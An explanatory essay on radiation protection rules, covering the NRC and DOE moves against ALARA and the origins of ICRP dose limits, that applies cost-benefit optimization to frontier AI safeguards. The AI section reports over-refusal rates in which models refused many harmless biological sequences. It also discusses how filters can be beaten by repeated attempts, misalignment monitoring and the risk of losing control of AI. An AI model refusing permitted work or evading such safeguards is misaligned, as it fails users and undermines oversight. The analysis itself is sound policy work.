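On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which aims to increase American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. The American Institute of Physics reports that the order criticized the existing approach to radiation as lacking a "sound scientific basis". The order required the NRC to reconsider LNT and ALARA and to consider "determinate" limits. Under such limits alone, an operator would only have to show that doses stayed below a fixed number.

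Two months later, Wagner and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, whose review disputed the evidence for harm at low doses, recommended a similar change. They would keep the annual limit for workers at 5 rem (50 mSv) but abolish ALARA below it. They also suggested that the government later consider a limit of 10 rem a year, along with a cap on cumulative dose, according to Nuclear News' *INL makes a case for eliminating ALARA and setting higher dose limits* (2025).

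The Energy Department was able to act before the NRC because it sets its own radiation rules for national laboratories, weapons sites and some experimental reactors. Energy Secretary Chris Wright initialed a memo against ALARA on January 9, 2026. Camacho (2026), in *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects*, reports that officials gave the change "high" urgency because of companies in the department's nuclear pilot programs. According to Facilities Dive, Wright justified the change by saying that ALARA rests on a flawed calculation of risk and adds unnecessary costs.

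The memo's effect was briefly unclear. On January 16, a department spokesperson told Exchange Monitor that ALARA standards had not been removed or modified "as of now" (*DOE denies ditching ALARA; review sought in 2025 executive order*). This may mean only that officials had decided to remove ALARA but had not yet rewritten the department's rules. By March, E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026) described the standard as gone from the department's regulations.

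The way the department made its rules added to the distrust. It had already rewritten other nuclear safety directives and shared them with companies, but did not publish them until a month after a news report revealed their existence, according to NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026). The department replied that the new orders removed redundant paperwork and did not loosen safety requirements.

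The NRC announced its own proposal on July 1, published it on July 15 and accepted comments until August 31. In July the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that tracks the agency's rules, listed December 31 as the date for the final version, but by September it had moved the date to February 17, 2027. In October the agency completed a different rule, on the use of test data from government demonstration reactors. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes that rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order. The ALARA rule still appears to be pending in early December 2026, so the existing requirement remains in force for civilian operators.

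### What the NRC would put in its place

The NRC's proposal is less radical than the executive order invited it to be. E&E News reported in March that a draft would drop LNT as well as ALARA. In the published version, the NRC keeps a linear model of risk because it found no alternative that scientists agree on and regulators could use. It also rejects purely determinate limits for cancer risk, and cites a 2020 analysis that concluded any safe threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, far below the annual limit for workers.

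The agency would replace ALARA with a "graded approach to dose management", in which specific doses trigger specific duties. The table gives the main examples from the proposed rule and its planned guidance.

| Expected annual dose | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| Worker, above 0.1 rem (1 mSv) | Gives the worker radiation safety training |
| Worker, above 0.5 rem (5 mSv) | Monitors the worker's individual dose |
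| Worker, above 5 rem (50 mSv) | Must use a special procedure for exceeding the annual limit |
| Member of the public, 0.025 rem (0.25 mSv) or more | Can compare the cost and benefit of further protection |

Most of these duties already exist. An operator could refuse any extra protection for a worker that cost more than $5,200 per person-rem averted, as long as the dose stayed within the rules. In the shield example, the operator would buy one shield and could stop there. This cost test is close to the method ICRP recommended in the 1970s, with no disproportion factor. The NRC would also accept other methods.

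For the public, the planned guidance would let operators skip the analysis whenever the projected dose is below 25 millirem a year. Suppose a facility gave each of 5,000 neighbors 20 millirem a year, far more than people near American plants actually receive. A filter costing $100,000 a year would halve the total dose of 100 person-rem. At $5,200 per person-rem, that would prevent $260,000 worth of harm a year, so an operator who optimized would install the filter, but the guidance would not require operators to consider it.

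The agency would also raise the constraint on radioactive releases from 10 to 25 millirem a year. By its own estimate, receiving the full amount for 70 years would add a fatal cancer risk of about one in 1,100, compared with one in 2,900 under the current constraint. A facility that exceeded 25 millirem would have to consider corrective action, but if the action cost too much, it could propose a higher constraint of its own, below the public limit of 100 millirem. When the Environmental Protection Agency studied 412 facilities for an earlier version of this rule, it found that most exposed neighbors to no more than 1 millirem and none exceeded 10. Existing facilities therefore seem to have little need for the higher constraint, although new ones might use it.

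The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says its approach still counts as optimization under IAEA standards and restores ALARA's original purpose. This is plausible for workers, provided that operators do compare costs with benefits, but harder to accept for the public. The agency argues that the only purpose of reducing doses below the public limit is to keep a margin below that limit. However, if risk is linear, as the agency still assumes, a smaller dose also means fewer cancers, and whether a reduction is worth its cost doesn't depend on how close anyone is to the limit.

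### Ambiguity, cost and safety culture

The best argument for the change is that people cannot reliably comply with a duty nobody can define. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the industry's main complaint is that "reasonable" is subjective, and that regulators have imposed requirements the safety case doesn't support. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, told Fortune (2026) that ALARA created a "moving target". Each improvement can become the new standard, so an operator who has done well has to do better the next year. According to the American Institute of Physics, some nuclear groups say that ALARA has come to mean "as low as possible". The word "reasonably" was meant to prevent this confusion with minimization.

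The NRC adds that an operator who fears a penalty will tend to adopt any measure without asking whether it is worthwhile. Over-caution may also harm the public if it keeps nuclear plants from replacing more dangerous sources of energy. When the agency rejected petitions to abolish ALARA in 2021, it explained that operators had to take only reasonable measures, not reduce doses to an absolute minimum. It still considers that description correct but now thinks practice has moved away from it.

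Defenders of ALARA reply that its vagueness is partly deliberate, because no regulator can list every cheap precaution in advance. In the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, a member of ICRP calls ALARA a "sweet spot" that can allow for the circumstances of each case. Others see it as the foundation of a culture in which workers look for ways to reduce doses without being told to. A list of thresholds might weaken that habit, since a supervisor who has completed every required step has no duty to look for another. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told Fortune that parts of the NRC's proposal, such as the rule on releases, could raise permitted doses in some cases even though the dose limits stay the same.

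The change looks modest by the agency's own estimates. The agency expects the whole package, which includes much besides the removal of ALARA, to save the industry about $9.5 million a year and regulators about $1 million, plus some savings it could not quantify. The quantified savings are very small when spread across more than 90 power reactors and thousands of other users of radioactive material, and they could not explain why new reactors are expensive. At $5,200 per person-rem, they equal the value of avoiding about 2,000 person-rem a year, which is at least a fifth of the collective dose that workers at American power reactors now receive. If the change raised doses by more than that, the harm would exceed the quantified savings.

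The agency doesn't expect this, because existing radiation programs would still comply and operators could keep them. McDermott reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh expects little change at today's large reactors but said companies designing smaller ones could move faster. Any large savings would therefore have to come from new designs, for example through thinner shielding or simpler layouts. Those choices are also the hardest to reverse if the risk turns out to be higher than expected, since adding concrete to a finished reactor building is much more expensive than including it in the plans. A company that wants to sell abroad may not save much, because some countries would still require ALARA. Law360's *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos* advises companies to check whether the savings would cover the cost of keeping a separate design for those countries.

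### The British review

In its 2025 review, Britain's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce similarly criticized a risk-averse culture in which regulators and operators pursue small reductions in risk at disproportionate cost. It asked for clearer guidance on when a risk is low enough. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the review drew on ICRP's own admission of uncertainty about low doses to argue for a more proportionate approach to very small doses, although both ICRP and the British authorities still support LNT.

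In one respect, the taskforce's criticism is harder to answer than the American one, because British law deliberately requires operators to spend more than a measure is worth. If operators also overestimate the risk and assume the worst about every uncertainty, they apply caution several times over. An operator who doubles the estimated dose and then uses a disproportion factor of 3 will pay up to six times the value of the expected benefit, perhaps without anyone having chosen that multiple. A regulator could correct this without abandoning ALARP by asking for realistic estimates of risk and applying the factor once, at the end.

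The NRC considered a similar remedy, keeping ALARA but clarifying that it requires only reasonable measures. According to Holland & Knight, the agency concluded that clarification alone would not settle the matter for long. It has some grounds for this conclusion, since its clear statement in 2021 evidently did not change practice enough to satisfy the agency. But it could have kept the general duty and adopted $5,200 per person-rem as a default stopping point, with exceptions for unusually high individual doses. That would have addressed the complaint about ambiguity while still requiring operators to look for cheap improvements at doses below the new thresholds.

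## Optimization of safeguards for frontier AI

Even if a frontier model passed a net-benefit test and stayed within whatever risk limit applied, the radiation principles would still require its developer to compare the available safeguards, reduce the remaining risk until further reductions were no longer reasonable, and repeat the process as circumstances changed. Applying this duty to AI is an inference, since developers have so far adopted only parts of it.

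### The safeguards a developer can compare

The main options differ in whom they burden as well as in what they cost.

| Safeguard | How it reduces risk | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Vetted users get the model first, so problems appear while few people can cause harm | Lost sales, and lost benefits for everyone who has to wait |
| Misuse filters | Separate programs screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones | Computing power, and refusals of harmless requests |
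| Monitoring | People or other AI systems review activity for misuse or misbehavior by the model | Computing power, staff and less privacy for users |
| Security for model weights | Fewer people and programs can reach the weights, so theft is harder | Equipment, and slower work for researchers |
| Delay | Safeguards have time to improve before the model is in use | Postponed benefits, and ground lost to competitors |

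A developer has to compare combinations of safeguards, because the value of each depends on the others. For example, a filter does nothing against a thief who has copied the weights and runs the model elsewhere. In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers of protection against misuse, so that each could catch what the others missed: access controls, instant filters, slower monitoring, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways around them.

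A developer that publishes a model's weights no longer controls the model and can't repeat the optimization when a better safeguard appears, so it would have to optimize the safeguards before release.

### What the safeguards cost

The best figures are for Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that the first published version increased computation by about 23% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. The next version checks every exchange with a filter that reuses calculations the model has already made and needs very little extra computation. It passes only suspicious exchanges to a second filter that needs more. The new system refuses 0.05% of traffic. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that compares companies' screening methods, puts the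 added computation at roughly 1%.

An average over all traffic can hide a much heavier burden on a few users. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how Claude models respond to requests to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxin sequences and 38% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins but only 7% of the harmless sequences. The difference on toxins is within the margin of error. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused no sequences of either kind. This was one specialized task, and a refusal doesn't prove that the model recognized a hazard. Still, Opus 4.8 seems to have been about as cautious as Sonnet 5 with toxins while refusing far fewer harmless sequences.

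Figures for the burden of other safeguards are harder to find. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that it uses tools to monitor all external use of the model for signs of misalignment, "with significant compute cost", but gives no number. Anthropic has built prototypes of isolated computing environments, partly to learn how much they would slow its staff down, but has not published any results on this.

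Developers publish even less about how much catastrophic risk a safeguard removes. *Exstill* reports that Anthropic's first filter reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%. That is roughly a twentyfold reduction per attempt, but if each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The filter's value therefore depends on whether the developer notices the failed attempts and closes the account, which the test didn't measure.

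### ALARP and harms of apparently infinite severity

The British duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) already has advocates in AI safety. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine safety cases for frontier AI, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. They object that most work on these safety cases starts too late, with tests of a finished model. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers build the case from the first design decisions until the system is retired.

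Feakins and colleagues propose that developers try to eliminate each hazard, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and then record the residual risk left after safeguards are in place. A "risk owner" decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. In their example, a model has learned about dangerous weapons from its training data, which is too large for the developer to clean completely. The developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Because that method is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. The risk owner may then accept that training on human feedback also makes the model more inclined to flatter its users.

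Engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, which is difficult when the harm is extinction. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this difficulty because it allows a risk owner to deploy a system once the cost of reducing the risk further is grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

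This doesn't work if the severity really is infinite. The value of a safeguard is

value = reduction in probability × severity

If a harm has infinite severity, a safeguard that lowers its probability by one in a trillion has infinite value, so no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. The developer would have to adopt every safeguard that had any effect, and the most effective one would usually be to keep the model switched off. The developer also couldn't choose between a weak safeguard and a strong one, since both would have infinite value.

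ALARP therefore requires a finite severity. At $13 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of about $100 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times the world's annual output. A safeguard that lowered the annual chance of extinction by one in a billion would then be worth about $100 million a year, or far more if future generations were also counted. This gives "grossly disproportionate" a meaning, but no test could show whether a safeguard had achieved a reduction that small. Feakins and colleagues don't propose a value for severity, so the risk owner, at present usually the company that wants to deploy, would have to choose one.

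A developer can avoid part of the problem by comparing safeguards with each other. If one reduces the chance of extinction twice as much as another for the same money, it is the better choice, however much avoiding extinction is worth. But the developer can't use this comparison to decide when to stop adding safeguards, which is the purpose of the word "reasonably".

### An illustrative calculation

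The same difficulty arises with much smaller catastrophes. In this invented example, a safeguard costs $50 million a year and halves the annual chance of some event from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. A life is again valued at $13 million.

| Deaths if the event happens | Expected deaths averted per year | Value per year | Worth $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | $6.5 million | No |
| 10,000 | 5 | $65 million | Yes |
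| 1 million | 500 | $6.5 billion | Yes |

The safeguard is worth its cost if the event would kill at least about 7,700 people. The safeguard is the same in every row, so the answer depends entirely on how many deaths the analyst assumes. With a million deaths, the safeguard would still be worth buying if the event were 100 times less likely. A British disproportion factor of 10 would make the safeguard compulsory even in the first row but would not change the other two answers.

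Using a range of severities doesn't remove the problem. Suppose 99% of such events would kill 1,000 people and 1% would kill a million. The average is about 11,000 deaths, so the safeguard is worth $71 million a year and passes. But more than 90% of that value comes from the million-death case, which the analyst probably knows least about.

Radiation protection rarely deals with so wide a range. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's old and new values for avoiding a person-rem differ by a factor of 2.6, whereas the severities in the table differ by a factor of 1,000. A developer that chose its own scenario could make almost any safeguard look unreasonable by assuming a small catastrophe. A workable duty would need an outside body to set the scenarios, or at least require developers to show their results across a standard range.

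### Anthropic's matching commitment and roadmap

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains what may be the closest thing to an optimization rule among AI developers. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard reduces the most important risks significantly better than its own, and it could adopt that safeguard at a comparable or lower cost, it promises "a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard". It will not necessarily delay development or deployment in the meantime.

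This resembles the British reliance on established good practice. It also handles cost sensibly, since a safeguard that one leading developer can afford is probably affordable for another. But under this clause, Anthropic has no duty to adopt a cheap and effective safeguard unless a competitor has adopted it first. Strong evidence may also be scarce, because companies keep the details of their safeguards from attackers and therefore from each other.

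Two related commitments are stricter and concern "highly capable" models, which can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic commits to delay as needed to meet a high standard of safety if it has a clear lead, or if all relevant competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk. Under the policy, it makes no such commitment when it lacks a clear lead and at least one relevant competitor cannot make such arguments.

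The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for better safeguards. In the October 19 version, Anthropic (2026) aims to automate investigations of cyberattacks by January 2027 and to keep comprehensive records of its critical AI development and use AI systems to search them for suspicious behavior. It aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027.

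Some decisions in the roadmap's history look like optimization. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed part of a project on extreme security because it expected more benefit from moving the staff to ordinary security improvements. It also finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons filters. In all 24 comparisons, the system matched or beat the best human entry in Anthropic's bounty program, and it took one or two days instead of weeks or months.

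Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company has also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data for conflicts with the principles it wants its models to follow. The check had found nothing that other reviews missed, and an operator who optimizes should be willing to drop a measure that adds nothing. However, Anthropic designed the check to find only problems that Claude itself could detect, so finding nothing new is weaker evidence than it would be from an independent test.

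Outsiders can't tell whether these were good decisions, because the roadmap gives neither the costs nor the expected reductions in risk. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research institute GovAI, considers the roadmap valuable for transparency but notes that it still relies largely on self-reporting. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the roadmap contains "public goals" and not commitments. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it failed to meet them. That rule is useful against backsliding, but it leaves the company free to decide how ambitious the initial goals are.

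### A model of how much to spend on safety

If nobody can agree on the value of avoiding a catastrophe, a regulator can set a limit on how much society will give up and ask for the largest reduction in risk within that limit. The economist Gan (2026) models this approach in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In the model, a single AI company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The regulator limits how much service customers may lose and allows no advance in capability to be delayed by more than 12 months.

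The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and it can arise in two ways:

monthly risk = (risk from operating at the current capability + risk from advancing further) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Slower progress adds months of operating risk at each level, but it also gives more time to build safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of risk by the same proportion. At full speed, 50% of computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The company's AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes that probability from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as an assumption.

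The table shows the chance of catastrophe under the best plans Gan found that can change the allocation in up to 12 steps. The first column is the share of their service that customers give up during the 18 months. The ranges depend on whether customers can use the computing power freed once capability research is complete.

| Service given up | Customers pay for all extra safety research | Capability research may also slow down |
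|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | – |
| 11.5% | 51% | 50–51% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 28–34% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 15–21% |

The returns diminish quickly. If the whole burden falls on customers, the first 11.5% of lost service lowers the risk by about 2.1 percentage points for each 1% lost. The next stage lowers it by about 0.65 points per 1%, and the last by about 0.17. An optimizer would stop where a further reduction in risk is no longer worth the lost service, but the budget is an input to the model, so the model doesn't identify that point.

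The timing of safety effort matters almost as much as the amount. With an 11.5% budget, devoting a constant 14.8% of computing power to safety research leaves a 58% risk. Starting with more than a third and returning to 5% halfway through leaves a 51% risk. Knowledge gained early reduces risk for the rest of the period, and customers lose less at the start because the models are weaker and computing power is scarcer. In earlier growth models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner, resources instead shift toward safety over time, because people gain less from further consumption as they get richer. Gan's result is the opposite partly because the danger ends after 18 months.

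The usefulness of a finished system determines whether the computing power for safeguards should come only from customers or also from capability research. If customers could eventually use more than about 64% of all computing power, delaying completion would lose a lot of value, so only customers should get less. Otherwise capability research should also slow down. It should also slow down if research already uses more than 64% of computing power, because a cut then causes less delay. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers. Based on that figure, the model implies that capability research should slow down, although the 73% also includes free users and some safety work.

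These numbers follow from the assumptions and are not estimates of the actual danger. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the 11.5% budget reduces it to 14%. Gan sets the productivity of safety research by assuming that a one-year pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which is a judgment nobody can test. The model also assumes that a regulator can distinguish safety research from capability research, which is hard because the same work often advances both.

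### Whether anyone can define "reasonable" when practice changes this fast

A standard of good practice needs some stability, but AI safeguards change quickly. The share of computing power used by Anthropic's filters fell from 23% to about 1% within roughly a year. For a developer that spends $5 billion a year on running its models, that would cut the yearly cost of the filters from $1.15 billion to $50 million. If the cheaper filter were the safeguard in the invented example above, it would be worth buying for any event that killed at least 7,700 people. At the older cost, the threshold would have been about 177,000 deaths.

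Unlike a fixed list of required safeguards, a duty to reconsider what is reasonable would therefore not go out of date quickly. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, recommend safety cases partly for this reason. A developer argues that the outcome is safe enough and can change its methods as better ones appear. The weakness, which American nuclear operators also complain about, is that nobody knows in advance what will satisfy the regulator. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a dated list of reference safeguards every few months and letting developers either use them or show that an alternative works as well. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into rigid standards, but a default that allows exceptions would avoid most of that problem.

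### Whether competition decides what is affordable

British law gives little weight to a developer's claim that it can't afford a safeguard its competitors don't have, because the law compares a measure's cost with the risk, not with the owner's means. But competition can also change how much good a safeguard does. If a cautious company delays its model and customers switch to a less careful competitor, the delay may reduce risk very little. Anthropic gave this as a reason for no longer promising to meet its full safety standards on its own. In April 2026 it added that the situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider, the company's policy had always warned that it might drop key commitments if others didn't adopt similar ones.

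This argument applies much more strongly to long delays than to safeguards that need few resources. A filter that uses 1% of computing power is unlikely to decide who leads the industry. Gan's model assumes a competitor is a year behind, and none of the main plans delays any advance by more than five and a half months, so competition never limits the delay. It would if the lead were only a few weeks. A legal duty on all developers would remove most of the disadvantage within one country, but foreign competitors not bound by it could still gain an advantage.

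### When reducing the risk is not enough

Optimization can also make a dangerous activity look responsible. A company that adds safeguards every month can point to real progress while the risk remains far too high, or even rises because its models are improving faster than the safeguards. OpenAI added its costly monitoring to GPT-6 Astra while acknowledging that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the technology news site The Stack, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". About a day later, the company announced that it would release Astra within days. The two statements are compatible, since Pachocki was warning about the pace of future development, not Astra. But adding more monitoring can't settle whether that development should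 continue.

Gan's model has the same gap. The company must finish developing its AI, and the best plan on the smallest budget leaves about an even chance of losing control. A regulator who considered only optimization could approve that plan, because it achieves nearly everything the budget allows. In radiation protection, the other two principles, justification and limits, are supposed to prevent this. For AI, the developer or regulator would have to reassess the risk that remains after the best reasonable safeguards, and stop the activity if that risk outweighs the benefits or exceeds a limit.

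## Individual dose limits: how the numbers were set and where they do not apply

Even a well-optimized plan can leave one person with much more risk than everyone else, so dose limits cap what any one person may receive. ICRP recommends that workers receive no more than 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, and no more than 50 mSv in any single year. Its limit for members of the public is 1 mSv a year. The United States has the same limit for the public but lets workers receive up to 50 mSv every year.

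At 5% per sievert, a year at the public limit adds a risk of fatal cancer of about one in 20,000. A year at 20 mSv adds one in 1,000, and a year at 50 mSv adds one in 400. ICRP has tried two ways of deciding how much risk is too much.

### Comparing radiation work with safe industries

The annual worker limit of 50 mSv was already about 20 years old when ICRP defended it with a numerical argument in Publication 26 (1977). In industries with good safety records, no more than about one worker in 10,000 died from the job each year. ICRP assumed that the average radiation worker would receive a tenth of the limit, or 5 mSv. It then estimated the risk at roughly 1% per sievert, which gave this worker a risk of about one in 20,000 a year. Radiation work therefore seemed at least as safe as those industries.

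ICRP gave up this method in 1990. Industrial safety standards change over time and differ between countries, and an industry's average death rate is a poor guide to the risk its most exposed worker should have to accept. The comparison also counted only deaths, and including injuries and non-fatal illness would have led to a higher limit. ICRP also saw little reason to believe that society expects every industry to be equally safe.

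By 1990 ICRP had also revised its estimate of the risk of fatal cancer for workers, to 4% per sievert. At that rate, an average dose of 5 mSv a year carried an annual risk of one in 5,000, twice the benchmark used in 1977.

### Judging which lifetime risks are unacceptable

For Publication 60, ICRP imagined workers who receive the same dose every year from age 18 to 65, and calculated the consequences of four possible limits.

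| Dose every year | Lifetime dose | Chance of dying from the radiation | Average loss of life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mSv | 0.5 Sv | 1.8% | 0.2 years |
| 20 mSv | 1.0 Sv | 3.6% | 0.5 years |
| 30 mSv | 1.4 Sv | 5.3% | 0.7 years |
| 50 mSv | 2.4 Sv | 8.6% | 1.1 years |

It then sorted risks into three bands. An unacceptable risk is one nobody should have to bear in the normal operation of an optional activity. A tolerable risk is unwelcome, but people can reasonably put up with it. A risk becomes acceptable once the operator has optimized protection. The dose limit marks the boundary between unacceptable and tolerable.

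ICRP judged that 50 mSv a year was probably too high. It expected most people to consider a more than 8% chance of dying from their job excessive, particularly in fairly new occupations that "should therefore be setting an example". It decided that a worker's lifetime dose should not exceed about 1 sievert, which works out at roughly 20 mSv a year.

The table is based on science, but choosing a row from it requires judgment. ICRP also found that even at 50 mSv a year, the increase in a worker's death rate was small compared with the difference between men's and women's death rates. Someone who gave that comparison more weight might have kept the old limit. ICRP calls its approach "inevitably subjective" and accepts that other societies may judge differently, though it would prefer them to express the difference through constraints.

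The five-year average was a compromise between a strict annual limit and a lifetime limit. An annual limit is inflexible, but a lifetime limit would let an employer use up a young worker's whole allowance in a few years, leaving the question of what work that person could do next. Cooper and colleagues advise Britain to apply a limit of 20 mSv to every year, since very few British workers receive more than that.

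For the public limit, the calculations gave ICRP "no easy basis for a judgement", so it also looked at natural radiation. Excluding radon, natural sources give people about 1 mSv a year, and at least twice that at high altitudes and in some geological areas. ICRP thought these differences could hardly be called unacceptable and set the limit at 1 mSv a year. It noted that even an extra 5 mSv a year would change death rates very little, so the same evidence could have supported a somewhat higher limit.

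Science has more influence on the separate limits for particular tissues, which are meant to keep doses below the threshold for injury. In 1990 ICRP kept its limit for the lens of a worker's eye at 150 mSv a year. Cooper and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that studies of Chernobyl clean-up workers and atomic bomb survivors conflicted with ICRP's view of cataract risk, and in 2011 ICRP cut the limit to an average of 20 mSv a year. But ICRP set the original eye and skin limits for the public at a tenth of those for workers, a factor it described as arbitrary.

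### What a limit means

Under the linear no-threshold model, an increase from 19.9 to 20.1 mSv adds the same risk as one from 1.0 to 1.2 mSv. The dose limit therefore does not separate safe doses from dangerous ones, although according to ICRP people often think it does. When a dose slightly exceeds the limit, the main concern is that the operator has lost control of the work. ICRP therefore recommends a thorough investigation of the plant and no special restriction on the worker's later exposure.

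The limit is also not a target, since a power station that gave every worker 19 mSv a year would almost certainly have missed cheap ways to reduce the doses. ICRP thinks writing limits into law encourages people to treat them as targets. Exceeding a limit can then be an offense, while an unnecessary dose just below it may attract no attention.

Before 1990 the dose limit was also meant to stop optimization from placing too much of the risk on a few people. ICRP then redefined the limit as the level above which exposure is unacceptable. That was too high for the earlier purpose, so ICRP introduced dose constraints. Reference levels serve a similar purpose in emergencies and existing exposure situations.

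| Type of number | What it applies to | Typical values | What happens if a dose exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose limit | One person's total from regulated sources | 20 mSv a year for workers, 1 mSv for the public | The operator has usually broken the law |
| Dose constraint | One source, at the planning stage | Up to 20 mSv a year for workers, often up to 0.3 mSv for the public | The operator finds out why and improves the plan |
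| Reference level | An emergency or an existing situation | 20–100 mSv in an emergency, 1–20 mSv a year in an existing situation | Authorities give priority to reducing the dose |

### Which doses count toward the limit

Suppose a contract welder receives 9 mSv at each of three power stations in one year. Each station has kept to a constraint of 10 mSv, but the welder's total is 27 mSv, which ICRP would not allow year after year. Employers of such workers therefore have to share dose records. For members of the public, Cooper and colleagues would also count doses from facilities' controlled releases in earlier years, because the radioactive material can remain in the environment and keep exposing people.

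The total counted against the limit excludes natural radiation and medical treatment, which under the linear model do not change the harm that a regulated dose adds. The limit also applies only to risks that somebody chooses to create, so it does not cover radon at home. ICRP lets governments set the reference level for that radon as high as 10 mSv a year, ten times the public limit for all regulated sources combined.

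### Patients and emergency workers

Dose limits do not apply to patients because they could rule out needed treatment. A cancer patient, for example, may need a dose to the tumor that would be fatal if the whole body received it. But without limits, some patients have received higher doses than they needed. In 1990 ICRP reported that doses from similar X-ray examinations differed by a factor of up to 100, and that hospitals could often reduce the doses cheaply without losing diagnostic information. Hospitals now compare their usual doses with diagnostic reference levels, which help them find unusually high doses but do not restrict what a doctor can do for a particular patient.

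After an accident, the source is out of control, and most of the remaining options for reducing doses, such as evacuation, do some harm themselves. ICRP advises against using dose limits to choose among them, because meeting the limits could require measures "out of all proportion to the benefit". It recommends instead setting a reference level of at most 100 mSv and planning to keep doses below it. Informed volunteers may exceed this level to save lives. During the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, the government raised the limit for emergency workers from 100 to 250 mSv, and six workers received more than 250.

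### Schoolchildren in Fukushima

The accident also contaminated school playgrounds. On April 19, 2011, about five weeks after it began, Japan's education ministry announced that schools in Fukushima Prefecture could use their playgrounds normally if the outdoor radiation was below 3.8 microsieverts an hour. It derived this figure from a dose of 20 mSv a year, assuming that a child spent 8 hours a day outdoors and 16 hours in a wooden house that blocked 60% of the radiation:

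3.8 × (8 + 16 × 0.4) × 365 ≈ 20,000 microsieverts = 20 mSv

Where the reading was higher, children were supposed to spend only about an hour a day outside.

Toshiso Kosako, a radiation safety expert who was advising the prime minister, resigned in protest at the end of April. Kosako pointed out that very few nuclear workers receive 20 mSv in a year and refused to accept that figure for primary school children. At 5% per sievert, a year at 20 mSv carries a risk of one in 1,000. ICRP considers that the risk from exposure in early childhood may be up to about three times the average.

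The ministry's number was consistent with ICRP's advice. Land contaminated by an accident is an existing exposure situation, so the public limit of 1 mSv did not apply, and 20 mSv is at the top of ICRP's recommended range for reference levels. In March ICRP had advised Japan to use that range, with 1 mSv a year as the long-term goal. The ministry expected actual doses to be well below 20 mSv, and a much lower figure might have forced many schools to close or families to move. Moving people could be deadly, and Fukushima Prefecture later attributed more than 2,000 deaths, mostly of elderly people, to evacuation and other hardships that followed the disaster.

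A reference level is supposed to be where optimization begins, but the ministry at first treated it more like a line between safe and dangerous. Below 3.8 microsieverts an hour, it asked for little more than precautions such as washing hands. Removing contaminated soil was a better measure, and the city of Koriyama began scraping it off its playgrounds within days of the announcement. On May 27 the ministry adopted a goal of 1 mSv a year for the time children spent at school and offered to help pay for removing soil. In August it lowered the 3.8 threshold to 1 microsievert an hour. A level of 20 mSv was therefore easier to defend as a trigger for evacuation, which is disruptive and dangerous, than as a standard for playgrounds that a city could clean with a digger.

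### Limits on the risk of accidents

For accidents, which dose limits do not cover, ICRP uses risk constraints. It recommends that a person's risk of death from potential exposures stay below 2 in 10,000 a year for workers and 1 in 100,000 a year for members of the public. The figure for workers equals the risk from a routine dose of 5 mSv, assuming a 4% risk of death per sievert. If an accident at a plant would certainly kill a neighbor, its chance of happening would have to be below 1 in 100,000 a year.

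These constraints apply to one source at a time. In Publication 60, ICRP considered a limit on each person's total risk from accidents but did not recommend one, because nobody can observe accident probabilities directly or reliably add them up across every possible sequence of events. ICRP therefore has no numerical limit on accident risk to match the dose limit, and no cap on the combined risk to someone who lives near several plants.

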